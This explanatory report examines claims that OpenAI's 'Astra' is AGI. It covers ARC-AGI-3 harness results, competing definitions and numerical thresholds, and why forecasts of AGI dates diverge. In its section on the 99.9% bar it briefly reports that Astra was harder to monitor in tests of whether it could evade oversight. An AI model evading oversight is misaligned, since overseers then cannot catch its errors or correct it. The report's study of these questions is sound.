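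ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies because it gives them all the same minimal interface. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. With the Provider Adapter, a score partly reflects how well a company has designed its memory features.

There is also a good case for the higher figure. A person playing one of these games remembers her reasoning from the previous move, whereas a model using the Standard harness has only its notes. Runs with the Provider Adapter were more than three times faster overall, and they used about half as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) in the cases that Astra solved with both harnesses. Much of Astra's work in the Standard runs may therefore have been repeating earlier reasoning. For a customer who can use OpenAI's memory features, the higher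 figure probably better predicts how Astra would do on similar games.

At the max setting, Astra gained 36 points when it could keep its reasoning as well as its notes, so how a model remembers matters a good deal, at least in these games. Brockman, however, told Stratechery that it is a detail whether a model remembers by writing notes or in some other way, and that notes had gone "unreasonably far".

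ARC Prize calls Astra a major step but doesn't claim that it is AGI. It had said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, while much of the real world has neither. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue more broadly in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that claims of AGI confuse high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world.

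Forrester's case for Astra relies partly on a misreading of these results. It connects the 62.7% score with software libraries that Astra wrote during play. ARC Prize observed those libraries when Astra used a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it run code. In one maze game, Astra wrote programs for navigation, combat and predicting guards' movements. ARC Prize attributes the PRO-LONG results to the model and its tools together, and the people in its tests had no such tools.

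### The AGI Society's comparison

Four days after Huang's post, the AGI Society, which has an academic conference and journal, assessed Astra against tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. It found that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that no test of AGI is generally accepted.

The comparison begins with the Turing test and the Lovelace Test, which requires a system to create something its designers can't explain from how they built it. For both tests, the AGI Society lists evidence from earlier GPT models instead of a result for Astra. The claim is about Astra, and although a newer model can usually do what an older one did, the Lovelace Test in particular depends on what a system's own designers can explain.

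The AGI Society applies the same rule to a proposed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, an unsolved question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI disclosed the proof within days of the AGI claims. A more capable internal model produced it, and Astra then helped to formalize and check it. Crediting Astra with the discovery would combine the abilities of two systems, but Metaculus requires one system to pass every test. Both of Metaculus's AGI questions were still open in late October, so its administrators had not accepted Astra as even "weakly" general, though perhaps only because nobody had run the required tests.

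Astra's other scores vary widely. OpenAI reports 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Several Claude models did better on Humanity's Last Exam, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra*. Anyone who calls Astra AGI because of its scores therefore has to explain why those models aren't AGI too, or accept that more than one system has reached AGI.

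Low scores on these tests don't show that Astra is below human level. Humanity's Last Exam covers so many specialist subjects that probably no single person could get 57%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* notes that OpenAI left out one of its own benchmarks of economic work. That omission may matter more than the low scores, because OpenAI's charter defines AGI by such work.

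### What the sceptics would require

Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that he'd be amazed if Astra had matched *all* human cognitive abilities. That amounts to requiring a system to pass every part of a very long list, which is stricter than OpenAI's "most". Walsh also confidently predicted that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't, but he didn't name a task that Astra had failed.

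Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney told Information Age that no definition is stable enough to judge Astra against. OpenAI has also described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", and she asked which humans, at what tasks and with what tools. Her objection is a good reason to reject Brockman's claim as unproven, but it doesn't show that the claim is false, because denying that Astra is AGI also requires a definition.

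Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of language models, answered Huang within hours. Forrester quotes his complaint that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks, and said that completing at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. Forrester objects that several of the tasks seem to require superintelligence, and that Marcus had already helped to develop *A Definition of AGI*, whose standard is a well-educated adult. Because the two standards differ, a system could meet one years before the other.

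Goertzel has used Astra and finds that it works faster than he does but does nothing he couldn't do himself. Taken alone, that would count in Astra's favour under any definition that asks for human-level work. He objects that it lacks a creative spark, but gives no test for one. Agüera y Arcas, who had already called the leading models of 2023 AGI, told Musser that the decisive step was mastering language. On his view, Astra is AGI, but AGI arrived before its release.

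### Astra and the bars of 99.9% and 80%

The two-threshold definition of AGI requires 99.9% accuracy on critical tasks and 80% on hypothetical ones. The games in ARC-AGI-3 aren't critical tasks, because a wrong move harms nobody, and they aren't hypothetical ones, because they have definite solutions. Astra's 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3 therefore matches the threshold for critical tasks only by coincidence.

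None of the other scores comes from a set of tasks that testers labelled critical in advance. Some of the sets are too small to support a claim of 99.9% accuracy. FrontierMath Tier 4 has only a few dozen problems, and even a perfect score on 50 problems would be compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6%. Axios noted at the launch that it was not yet clear how well Astra could do advanced work without critical errors. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, which makes it riskier to rely on somebody catching its mistakes.

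The OSWorld result does allow a conditional judgement. Suppose a share w of the critical tasks consists of computer work as hard as OSWorld 2.0, where Astra succeeds 72.6% of the time, and Astra is perfect on everything else. Its accuracy on critical tasks is then

$$1 - 0.274\,w$$

This falls below 99.9% once w exceeds about 0.4%, or four tasks in a thousand. Astra would therefore probably fail the critical bar if the tasks included even a little computer work as hard as the benchmark. It could still pass if critical computer work were much easier, as copying a dose from one form to another might be.

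There is almost no public evidence on whether Astra meets the 80% threshold, because none of these benchmarks measures how often informed graders accept its answers to hypothetical questions. This half of the definition would be fairly easy to test. Grading 400 answers would give a margin of error of about four percentage points, although the result would still depend on the graders.

Passing the accuracy threshold on critical tasks takes about 3,000 error-free trials, but ten errors in a run of that length would be strong evidence that Astra falls short.

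## Objections to any numerical bar for AGI

Some critics object to defining AGI by any threshold, so OpenAI could run thousands of trials on Astra and publish every error without persuading them.

### Whether crossing a threshold changes anything

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who describe AI as a "normal technology", argue that no level of capability marks a sudden change in AI's impact. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which made sense as a goal for the Manhattan Project because nobody could miss the explosion and using the bomb had immediate effects. They expect the arrival of AGI to be neither obvious nor immediately important.

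Narayanan and Kapoor think AGI's expected effects on jobs, growth and security will come only after companies build products, train staff and reorganize work, and after lawmakers adapt the rules. This took decades with electricity and computers. A hospital that buys a system with 99.9% accuracy still has to connect it to patient records, teach nurses to use it and settle who pays for its mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect the total effect to be small. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of their views, points out that they call electricity and the internet normal technologies, as they do AI.

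They also see a problem with definitions based on economic value, such as the one in OpenAI's charter. When AI makes some kind of work cheap, that work loses value and people move to other work. A system that could do 60% of today's valuable work might, with the same abilities, do a much smaller share of the work that is valuable in ten years.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the premise that advanced AI will spread slowly. Some effects also require very little adoption. A company can use AI to speed up its own research without waiting for hospitals or lawmakers, and METR tentatively concluded that Anthropic has sped up its research with AI.

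Narayanan and Kapoor may accept part of this reply. They wrote *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) with forecasters who expect AI to transform the world within a decade. According to its abstract, AI is mostly a normal, tool-like technology before any "strong" AGI emerges. On that view, a much higher threshold could still matter.

Lower thresholds can matter in particular jobs. Weinberg, in *Is runaway AI coming in years or decades?*, quotes Narayanan and Kapoor on the "extremely strong safety-related speed limits in highly consequential tasks", which regulators often enforce. If a regulator requires a certain success rate for a job, use of AI there can jump when a system reaches it. But the required rate differs from job to job. If the rates run from 90% to 99.999%, and each added nine of reliability takes as long as it did during Karpathy's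 years at Tesla, AI systems will qualify for these jobs gradually, over seven to ten years.

The argument is therefore convincing against the idea that everything will change on a single day, but much weaker against numerical bars for particular jobs. It shows that when AGI arrives may matter less than people think, but not that AGI can't be defined.

### Generality depends on the mix of tasks

*The Relativity of AGI* makes a more technical objection, that no system is general in itself, only relative to a particular mix of tasks. The paper requires an AGI to meet nine conditions: breadth, adapting to a new task, transferring what it has learned, combining skills, robustness, autonomy, using tools, realistic confidence and obeying constraints. The breadth condition is an accuracy threshold:

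$$\mathbb{P}_{\tau\sim\mu}\bigl(\Pi(\tau,A;B)\ge\theta\bigr)\ge 1-\delta$$

Testers draw each task τ at random from a mix μ. System A's performance score Π must reach a threshold θ on at least a share 1 − δ of the tasks, within a budget B for computing, time and data. Setting δ to 0.001 gives the 99.9% bar.

The paper's central theorem is that a system can be AGI under one mix of tasks and not under another. The proof compares a mix containing only a task the system does well with a mix containing only a task it does badly. It assumes only that performance varies between tasks, which is hard to dispute. For example, the system that got newborns' doses wrong could pass on an adult ward and fail on a maternity ward.

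Another theorem shows that the lowest average a system can get, across all mixes of a finite list of tasks, is its score on its worst task. The paper concludes that no bar for average performance can be independent of the mix. But the theorem also implies that a system that reached the bar on every task would pass under every mix. This is the strictest form of the pass-every-part rule, and probably no person could meet it on a broad list of tasks.

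The paper also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can turn a pass into a fail, but its proof replaces a larger share of the tasks than the definition allows the system to fail. The mix matters more for the 99.9% bar on critical tasks than for the 80% bar on hypothetical ones. If a system made no errors on the original mix, testers would have to replace just over one task in 1,000 with tasks it fails to push it below the 99.9% bar, and more than one in five to push it below the 80% bar. A system that already makes errors would fail after a smaller change. At 99.95% accuracy on critical tasks, replacing about one task in 2,000 would be enough, and at 90% accuracy on hypothetical tasks, about one in nine.

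Several of the other results are weaker than they sound. The paper's proof that no system can be robust to every kind of change in its tasks works only if the definition allows no failures. If rewording a request harms performance on one task in a million and the definition allows 5% failures, the system still qualifies. Another result in the paper is that no finite test can decide whether a system is AGI under every possible mix of tasks. This is true of borderline cases, since a few thousand trials can't distinguish a failure rate of 0.0999% from one of 0.1001%. But any measured limit has that problem, including the legal blood alcohol limit for drivers.

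A further theorem concerns learning from practice. If a system practises on n tasks drawn from the mix, the expected gap between its average score on them and its average on new tasks is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2I}{n}}$$

where I measures how much the trained system depends on which tasks it happened to practise on. With 10,000 tasks and an I of 50, the gap is at most ten percentage points. The paper infers that practice scores are unreliable evidence when I is small, which seems to be backwards, because a small I makes the gap smaller.

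According to the last theorem, no computer program can correctly decide for every system, from its description, whether it is AGI. The paper concludes that an AI cannot certify itself or its successors as AGI in this way. The proof uses Rice's theorem, which concerns programs that may run forever, but the paper gives every system a limited budget. A checker with a larger budget could therefore run the system on each task and record the results, at least if the list of tasks is finite. Even if the theorem holds, testers can gather strong statistical evidence about a particular system.

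The paper calls dates for AGI "category errors" when forecasters don't specify the tasks and the scoring. This criticism is fair for a headline that gives a year but no test. It doesn't apply to Metaculus's questions, which specify both the tasks and the scoring. The objection is therefore a good reason to describe the tasks in detail, not to give up on numerical bars.

### Disagreements about what AI should be for

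The 2025 position paper *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* describes six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse. One is the illusion of consensus, in which people use the same word and assume they want the same thing. An investor who wants profits, a scientist who wants to understand the mind and a doctor who wants fewer misdiagnoses could all support building AGI but disagree about which tasks it should do first.

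The paper compares AGI with privacy and fairness. Researchers now widely accept that fairness has several incompatible mathematical definitions, which reflect different values, so better data would not show which one is correct. Even "generality" has at least eight meanings in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system can do, the variety of data it can handle and its performance on material it was not trained on.

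A figure of 99.9% looks like a neutral measurement, but it depends on someone's decisions about which harms count as serious and which tasks to leave out. A numerical bar can also distort research if people are rewarded for reaching it. The paper objects that researchers gain money and reputation from top benchmark scores that poorly predict performance in real use, and it is somewhat sceptical even of the ARC tests for this reason. If a government paid developers to reach 99.9% on a fixed list of critical tasks, they would have little reason to work on anything the list omitted.

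The paper concedes that better definitions might avoid these traps, and it credits "Levels of AGI" with separating disagreements about goals, predictions and risks. It still rejects AGI as a goal, because people usually want AGI to unify the whole field, whereas the paper recommends many specific goals. It also predicts that the term will attract hype however carefully researchers define it.

This is a strong case against organizing a field around AGI. It has less force against forecasters, who can predict when a system will pass a test without wanting anyone to build that system. A published test also provides some of the specificity the paper calls for. Readers of the two-bar definition can see, and object, that it rewards accurate drug doses but does not measure, for example, the cost of treatment.

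### A region with vague borders

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, defends the term "AGI" by comparing it to a region with vague borders. A traveller far away knows which direction to go, and the ambiguity grows only on arrival. For example, someone driving from Paris to the Alps knows to head southeast, even though people may disagree about which village is the first in the Alps.

The comparison helps explain why arguments about the definition have intensified as models have improved. In the example based on METR's time horizons, changing the required success rate moved the date of AGI by more than five years. A forecaster in 2000 who expected AGI around 2050 could ignore that difference, but it is longer than the entire remaining wait for a forecaster who now expects AGI in 2030.

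Irving's comparison is a good defence of using "AGI" to describe a direction, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular system is AGI. It also assumes that everyone has broadly the same goal, whereas the investor, the scientist and the doctor may want different things.

### Contracts, policies and forecasts

Rules often need a precise line through a vague category. Nobody thinks people suddenly become mature on their 18th birthday, but election officials have to know who can vote. A bar for AGI could be just as arbitrary and still useful if a contract, policy or forecast depended on it.

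Microsoft and OpenAI made some terms of their agreement depend on AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows how the agreement changed. An earlier test for AGI was reportedly $100 billion in profit. In October 2025, the companies announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights until AGI, and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

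The companies changed the terms again in April 2026. Microsoft (2026) announced that its license would run through 2032 and no longer be exclusive. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison interprets this as the end of the AGI clause. The change shows that a contract can use a calendar date, which no panel has to verify, instead of AGI. The companies didn't publicly explain the change, so it doesn't prove that they found the clause unworkable.

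Safety policies can also avoid the term AGI, as Anthropic and OpenAI do when they tie precautions to particular dangerous capabilities. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that a definition meant to trigger protective measures should do so early and tolerate false alarms. The 99.9% bar would trigger them too late, because a system that succeeds in half its attempts to break into computer networks is already dangerous.

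Many decisions require a clear test, but not necessarily a test of AGI. Even forecasters, who need a stated test, can ask about something narrower.

### Five criteria for a usable definition

*Definitional alignment* asks how well a definition would let independent people settle a claim that AGI has arrived. The paper, from June 2026, rates definitions as high, partial or low on five criteria:

1. Testability: whether the definition provides a test whose result others can reproduce.
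2. Generality: whether it requires breadth across areas fixed in advance, or success on tasks the system wasn't prepared for.
3. Autonomy: whether it clearly states if the system must act autonomously. Either answer can score high.
4. Standard: whether it specifies the comparison group or fixed score precisely enough to test.
5. Stability: whether results stay comparable over time, with a record of any changes to the rules.

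The table gives the ratings for five families of definitions.

| What the definition counts | Example rated | Testability | Generality | Autonomy | Standard | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | A composite of common wordings | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economic value | OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Position on a scale | "Levels of AGI" | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
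| Human mental abilities | *A Definition of AGI* | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Efficiency of learning | The ARC-AGI tests | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

No family scores high on every criterion. The ARC-AGI tests get only a partial rating for stability because the second version was harder than the first, so scores on the two aren't directly comparable. The paper also considers the view that AGI should have no single definition, rating it low on testability and leaving the other ratings blank.

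By design, the paper doesn't add up the ratings. It also records separately who wrote a definition, who benefits from the verdict, who certifies success, whether anyone can check or appeal the decision, and who may change the rules. A definition can score well on all five rated criteria even if the company that profits from a pass also decides whether its system passed.

As an example, the paper examines the claim that AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim could succeed under the first family of definitions but failed under the fourth, which requires a system to match such an adult across all ten domains. Both families use the same adult as the standard but differ in what the system must match.

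These ratings are one researcher's judgements, and the paper acknowledges that nobody has tested whether other people would reach the same ones. It also doesn't rate a definition with two bars. An informal application of its rules to the illustrative version, which is not a result from the paper, gives a partial rating on every criterion:

- Testability is partial because the bars are exact, but the definition comes with no list of tasks or instructions for graders.
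- Generality is partial because the definition requires a broad set of tasks without naming the areas it must cover.
- Autonomy is partial because nobody checks the system's work on critical tasks, but the definition doesn't say whether the system must set its own goals.
- The standard is partial because a fixed score of 99.9% avoids the dispute over which people to compare with, while the 80% depends on unspecified graders.
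- Stability is partial because testers fix the tasks in advance, but no rule covers later changes, such as moving a task from hypothetical to critical.

OpenAI's charter contains no numbers and has the same ratings, so exact percentages do little to make a definition usable if the rest of it is vague. A list of required areas, a sentence about autonomy and dated versions of the task labels would improve the two-bar definition more than adding a decimal place to its percentages.

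### Publishing success rates instead of a verdict

Developers could avoid the verdict altogether and publish a profile of success rates for different kinds of task. Suppose a system had these results:

| Kind of task | Result |
|---|---|
| Setting drug doses without review | 2 errors in 6,300 trials |
| Sending payments without review | 12 errors in 6,000 trials |
| Answering speculative questions about history | Graders accept 336 of 400 answers |

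If these were all the tasks in the two-bar definition, the system would fail, because it made 14 errors on 12,300 critical tasks, an accuracy of 99.89%. But a verdict of "not AGI" would omit the error rates that a hospital or a bank needs. From the profile, a hospital could see that the error rate for doses is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, and a bank could see that about one payment in 500 went wrong.

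A profile of success rates for different kinds of task also answers much of the objection in *The Relativity of AGI*. Users can weight each rate by how often that kind of task occurs in their own work, instead of accepting somebody else's mix. The profile also allows the many specific goals that *Stop treating 'AGI'* recommends, since a developer can work on one kind of task without claiming progress towards a single overall goal.

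The profile doesn't settle every dispute. Somebody still has to choose the rows, and a developer might leave out the ones where its system does badly. A row can also hide a weakness, and splitting the critical rows further to expose it would take thousands more trials.

People would probably also keep arguing about whether the system was AGI. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, prefers to write "human-level AI" because experts use "AGI" in such different ways. In *First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack*, she calls its vaguer sound an advantage, because readers are less likely to mistake it for a technical term with an agreed meaning.

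The profile is more useful to a hospital or a bank than a verdict on whether a system is AGI. Forecasters could use it too, by asking when a system will first set 6,300 doses with no more than two errors. Anyone could check the answer, but it would not provide the single date that most people want from a forecast about AGI.

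## Why the predicted dates differ

In autumn 2026, published dates for AGI ranged from 2027 to the end of the century. Metaculus's October medians of 2027 and 2030 and Karpathy's estimate of a decade are all early in that range. Forecasters disagree about what counts as AGI, how good present systems are, how fast they will improve, and whether a system has to be in use before it counts. Most differences between two dates come from several of these disagreements.

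### Current forecasts

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI venues four times since 2016. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the newest round gives a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. AI Impacts published this result in September 2026 but surveyed the researchers in December 2024, so they had not seen any of the models of 2025 and 2026.

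The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of AI experts, the public and superforecasters (generalists with a strong record of prediction), uses a longer definition. It requires a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, and that costs at most five times as much to run as the human labor. Panelists predicted whether most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance and, if it happens, a median year of 2050.

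The experts' 2050 date assumes that AGI happens before 2100, which makes their forecast sound earlier than it is. Their medians also include a 75% chance by 2065, under the same assumption. Without that assumption, someone who held exactly these views would give AGI only a 40% chance by 2050 and a 50% chance by about 2057.

The AI Futures Project predicts when AI will reach milestones such as the automated coder, which exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder as mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's as mid-2030. The project reported slightly shorter timelines in August. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody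 deliberately slows development. This milestone is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Such a system could presumably replace the software engineers too.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in the second half of 2026 that AGI could arrive in two to three years. *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide, 2026) reports that his estimate was five to ten years in December 2025 and around 2030 in May 2026. *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) quotes his January definition, which covered "all the cognitive capabilities" humans can exhibit, including inventing a theory like general relativity or a new genre of art. He also added physical skill. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports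 that Hassabis means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. That sounds easier to achieve, but it may just be a journalist's summary, and Hassabis also proposed an "Einstein Test", so it is unclear whether a looser definition explains any of the change in his date.

The investor Nathan Benaich ends the nine predictions in his *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027". He doesn't define AGI, as Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. Benaich grades his predictions each year, and counted two of last year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. Next year he will have to decide what AGI means before he can grade this one.

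Only a few forecasts specify a success rate. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers evaluate AI's output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from ordinary jobs. The researchers expect AI to succeed 88% to 97% of the time on most such tasks by 2030, counting work that is just good enough as a success.

| Forecaster | When stated | What must happen | Success rate | Date |
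|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' survey, via Portfolio | December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | Left open | 2042 |
| The same survey, with another question | December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | Left open | 2098 |
| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AI outperforms top professionals at non-physical work | Left open | 2050, if before 2100 |
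| Superforecasters, same survey | April–May 2026 | The same | Left open | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Automated coder | 80% on year-long software tasks, as a stand-in | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Automated coder | 80% on very long software tasks, as a stand-in | Mid-2030 |
| Mertens and colleagues | July 2026 | AI does most text-based tasks just well enough | 88–97% | 2030 |
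| Hassabis, via Tom's Guide | Second half of 2026 | AI has all human cognitive abilities | Left open | 2028–2029 |
| Benaich, via Lee | October 2026 | "AGI", undefined | Left open | 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Left open | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

A harder definition can have an earlier date. The definition in the first row requires machines to do every task, including physical ones, more cheaply than people. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition excludes physical work, lets the system fall short on a tenth of the tasks and allows it to cost five times as much as a person, yet its experts' date is eight years later. The definitions can't explain that gap, so it must come from who answered, when they answered and how they understood the question.

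### How far wording alone can move a date

The best evidence that wording affects the predicted dates comes from within AI Impacts' survey. AI Impacts asks some participants about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks others about "full automation of labor", meaning that for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply. In the 2023 round, with 2,778 participants, the median date was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. In the newest round, the medians were 2042 and 2098.

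The researchers put the date for occupations 56 years after the date for tasks, but it should be the same or earlier. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply could also do every occupation. Between 2016 and 2024, the date for tasks moved 19 years, from 2061 to 2042, so changing the question moved the date almost three times as far as eight years of AI progress did.

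According to Portfolio, the survey's researchers don't know why the gap is so large. People may think of an occupation as including the trust, laws and customs around it. The question about tasks, as worded in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), discourages this with instructions to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". But the definition for occupations also refers to machines that "could be built", so a careful reader would leave adoption out of both answers.

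Different people answered the two questions, but chance differences between the groups probably don't explain the gap, because the dates for occupations were much later in every round. The dates are less reliable than the gap between them. Only 10% of the invited researchers replied to the newest survey, and the team that ran it thinks it probably underrepresents staff of the leading AI companies, who now publish less in the venues it sampled.

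The predicted date also depends on how analysts combine the survey answers. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that they have to fit a probability curve to each person's answers and then merge the curves, and that both steps require judgement. As a simplified example, if five researchers gave 2030, 2032, 2040, 2080 and 2200, the middle answer would be 2040 but the average would be 2076.

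Even careful survey designers can describe their own questions loosely. In a footnote, the Forecasting Research Institute summarizes its AGI question as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, but its full definition uses a lower human standard, the 90th percentile. Comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that it revised an earlier report after a mistake involving a question in which panelists predict how others will judge.

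### Kokotajlo's cut from three years to one

A forecaster can also keep a definition and change the proxy used to measure it. Nobody can directly measure whether a company would rather lay off its engineers than give up AI, so the AI Futures Project estimates how long a model's time horizon at 80% success would have to be to meet that definition. In April 2026, Kokotajlo lowered his median estimate of the required horizon from three years to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. His date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

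He and his colleagues made three other changes at the same time. They switched to METR's enlarged task suite, added results for new models, and shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. They don't say how much each change contributed, but we can make a rough estimate by starting from Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, counting a year's work as 2,000 hours, and keeping the doubling time constant.

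| Required horizon | Wait if it doubles every 5.5 months | Wait if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | 68 months | 49 months |
| One year | 59 months | 43 months |

The lower requirement moves the predicted date six to nine months earlier and the faster doubling moves it another 16 to 19, so the lower requirement accounts for roughly a quarter to a third of the total change. Its share was probably smaller in the actual model, because that model allows growth to speed up over time, which would make the final doublings, from one year to three, quicker than the earlier ones.

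The post doesn't list Lifland as lowering his requirement, but his date still moved about as far, from early 2032 to mid-2030. The other changes were therefore enough to produce a shift of that size. The two causes also overlap in Kokotajlo's case, because he lowered his requirement in response to a new model.

### How good present systems are

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, considered it a huge weakness of their method that nobody knows which time horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite one would do. They added a method based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 2 means that engineers work twice as fast. If uplift is now $U_0$, the amount above 1 doubles every d months, and an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of $U^*$, the wait in months is

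$$d\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{U^*-1}{U_0-1}\right)$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates are 2 for present uplift, five months for its doubling time and 20 for the uplift required for the automated coder. These put the automated coder 21 months after August 2026, in May 2028. Raising the requirement to 32, the median in the full model, adds less than four months, so this method depends much less on the chosen threshold.

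The forecast date, however, depends heavily on the estimate of present uplift. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at about 4, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, and 1.04 would put the date in spring 2030, more than two and a half years later. Both figures are probably biased. Lifland and colleagues suspect that Anthropic's staff overestimate how much AI helps them, while METR thinks its own result is too low because developers who expected AI to be useful were less likely to take part.

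Companies' figures on how much work AI does cannot settle the dispute over dates. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's merged code as of November 2026, and that OpenAI's research organization used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. Neither figure measures uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up the work. If engineers spent as long checking Claude's code as they once spent writing it, AI could write nearly all of it without saving them time.

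Forecasters can read the same record in different ways. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared events with *AI 2027*, their scenario of rapid progress. They estimated progress at 58% to 66% of the scenario's pace when they averaged over categories of prediction, and at 75% when they averaged over individual predictions. Kokotajlo later estimated that a pace of 75% would lead to an automated coder in mid-2027, and a pace of 60% to one in early 2028.

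### How fast the trend will continue

Forecasters who agree about present systems must also estimate how quickly those systems will improve, and most have recently predicted progress that was too slow. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) fits a trend to METR's 50% time horizons using only models released before coding agents became common. All eight later frontier models exceeded that trend, typically by a factor of 3.6. If time horizons double every seven months, that puts these models about 13 months ahead of the trend.

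Experts have also underestimated progress on benchmarks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 on a set of hard programming problems, and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and their predictions for the next six months would have been accurate for six to 18 months.

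This record is a reason to distrust forecasts that assume a sudden slowdown, but the trend can still flatten. *The Customer Is the Builder* also warns that changes in which models and tasks were chosen may have affected the trend.

The AI Futures Project's latest revision depends on whether AI will speed up its own development. Lifland and colleagues say the largest influence on their new forecast was METR's report on Anthropic's faster progress. Lifland's median date for the superhuman AI researcher milestone moved from about 2030 to 2027, although its definition did not change.

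Success rates rise much more gradually in Mertens and colleagues' data. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Their 2030 forecast implies that failures would fall from about 30% to between 3% and 12%. If failures kept shrinking at the same proportional rate, models would reach 99.9% success between the second half of the 2030s and the 2050s. That is a very long extrapolation, but it shows how a forecaster could accept rapid progress and still expect models to take decades to become dependable.

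### Whether AGI has to be in use

A system may exist in a laboratory for months or years before anyone can buy it at a reasonable price. Under the AI Futures Project's milestones, it would count as soon as a company could use it internally. Under AI Impacts' question about tasks, it would count once it was feasible. The Forecasting Research Institute requires a commercial product below a set cost, and then waits for most of its panel to agree that the product qualifies.

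Suppose a company builds a system at the end of 2027 that outperforms professionals at all office work, but running it costs 20 times as much as employing them. If the cost halves every year, it reaches the limit of five times their cost at the end of 2029. The company might then spend a few months on safety tests, and the panel might need another year to be convinced. One forecaster could correctly say 2027 and another 2031, even though both expected the same events.

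Predicted dates also depend on whether they allow for deliberate delays. Until August 2026, forecasters at the AI Futures Project hadn't settled whether they were predicting what would actually happen or what would happen without government intervention and other slowdowns. Their supplementary materials implied the first, but some of the forecasters assumed the second. Lifland and colleagues have since chosen to forecast how soon each milestone would arrive if development went as fast as technically feasible, so a long pause in AI development would not prove their dates wrong.

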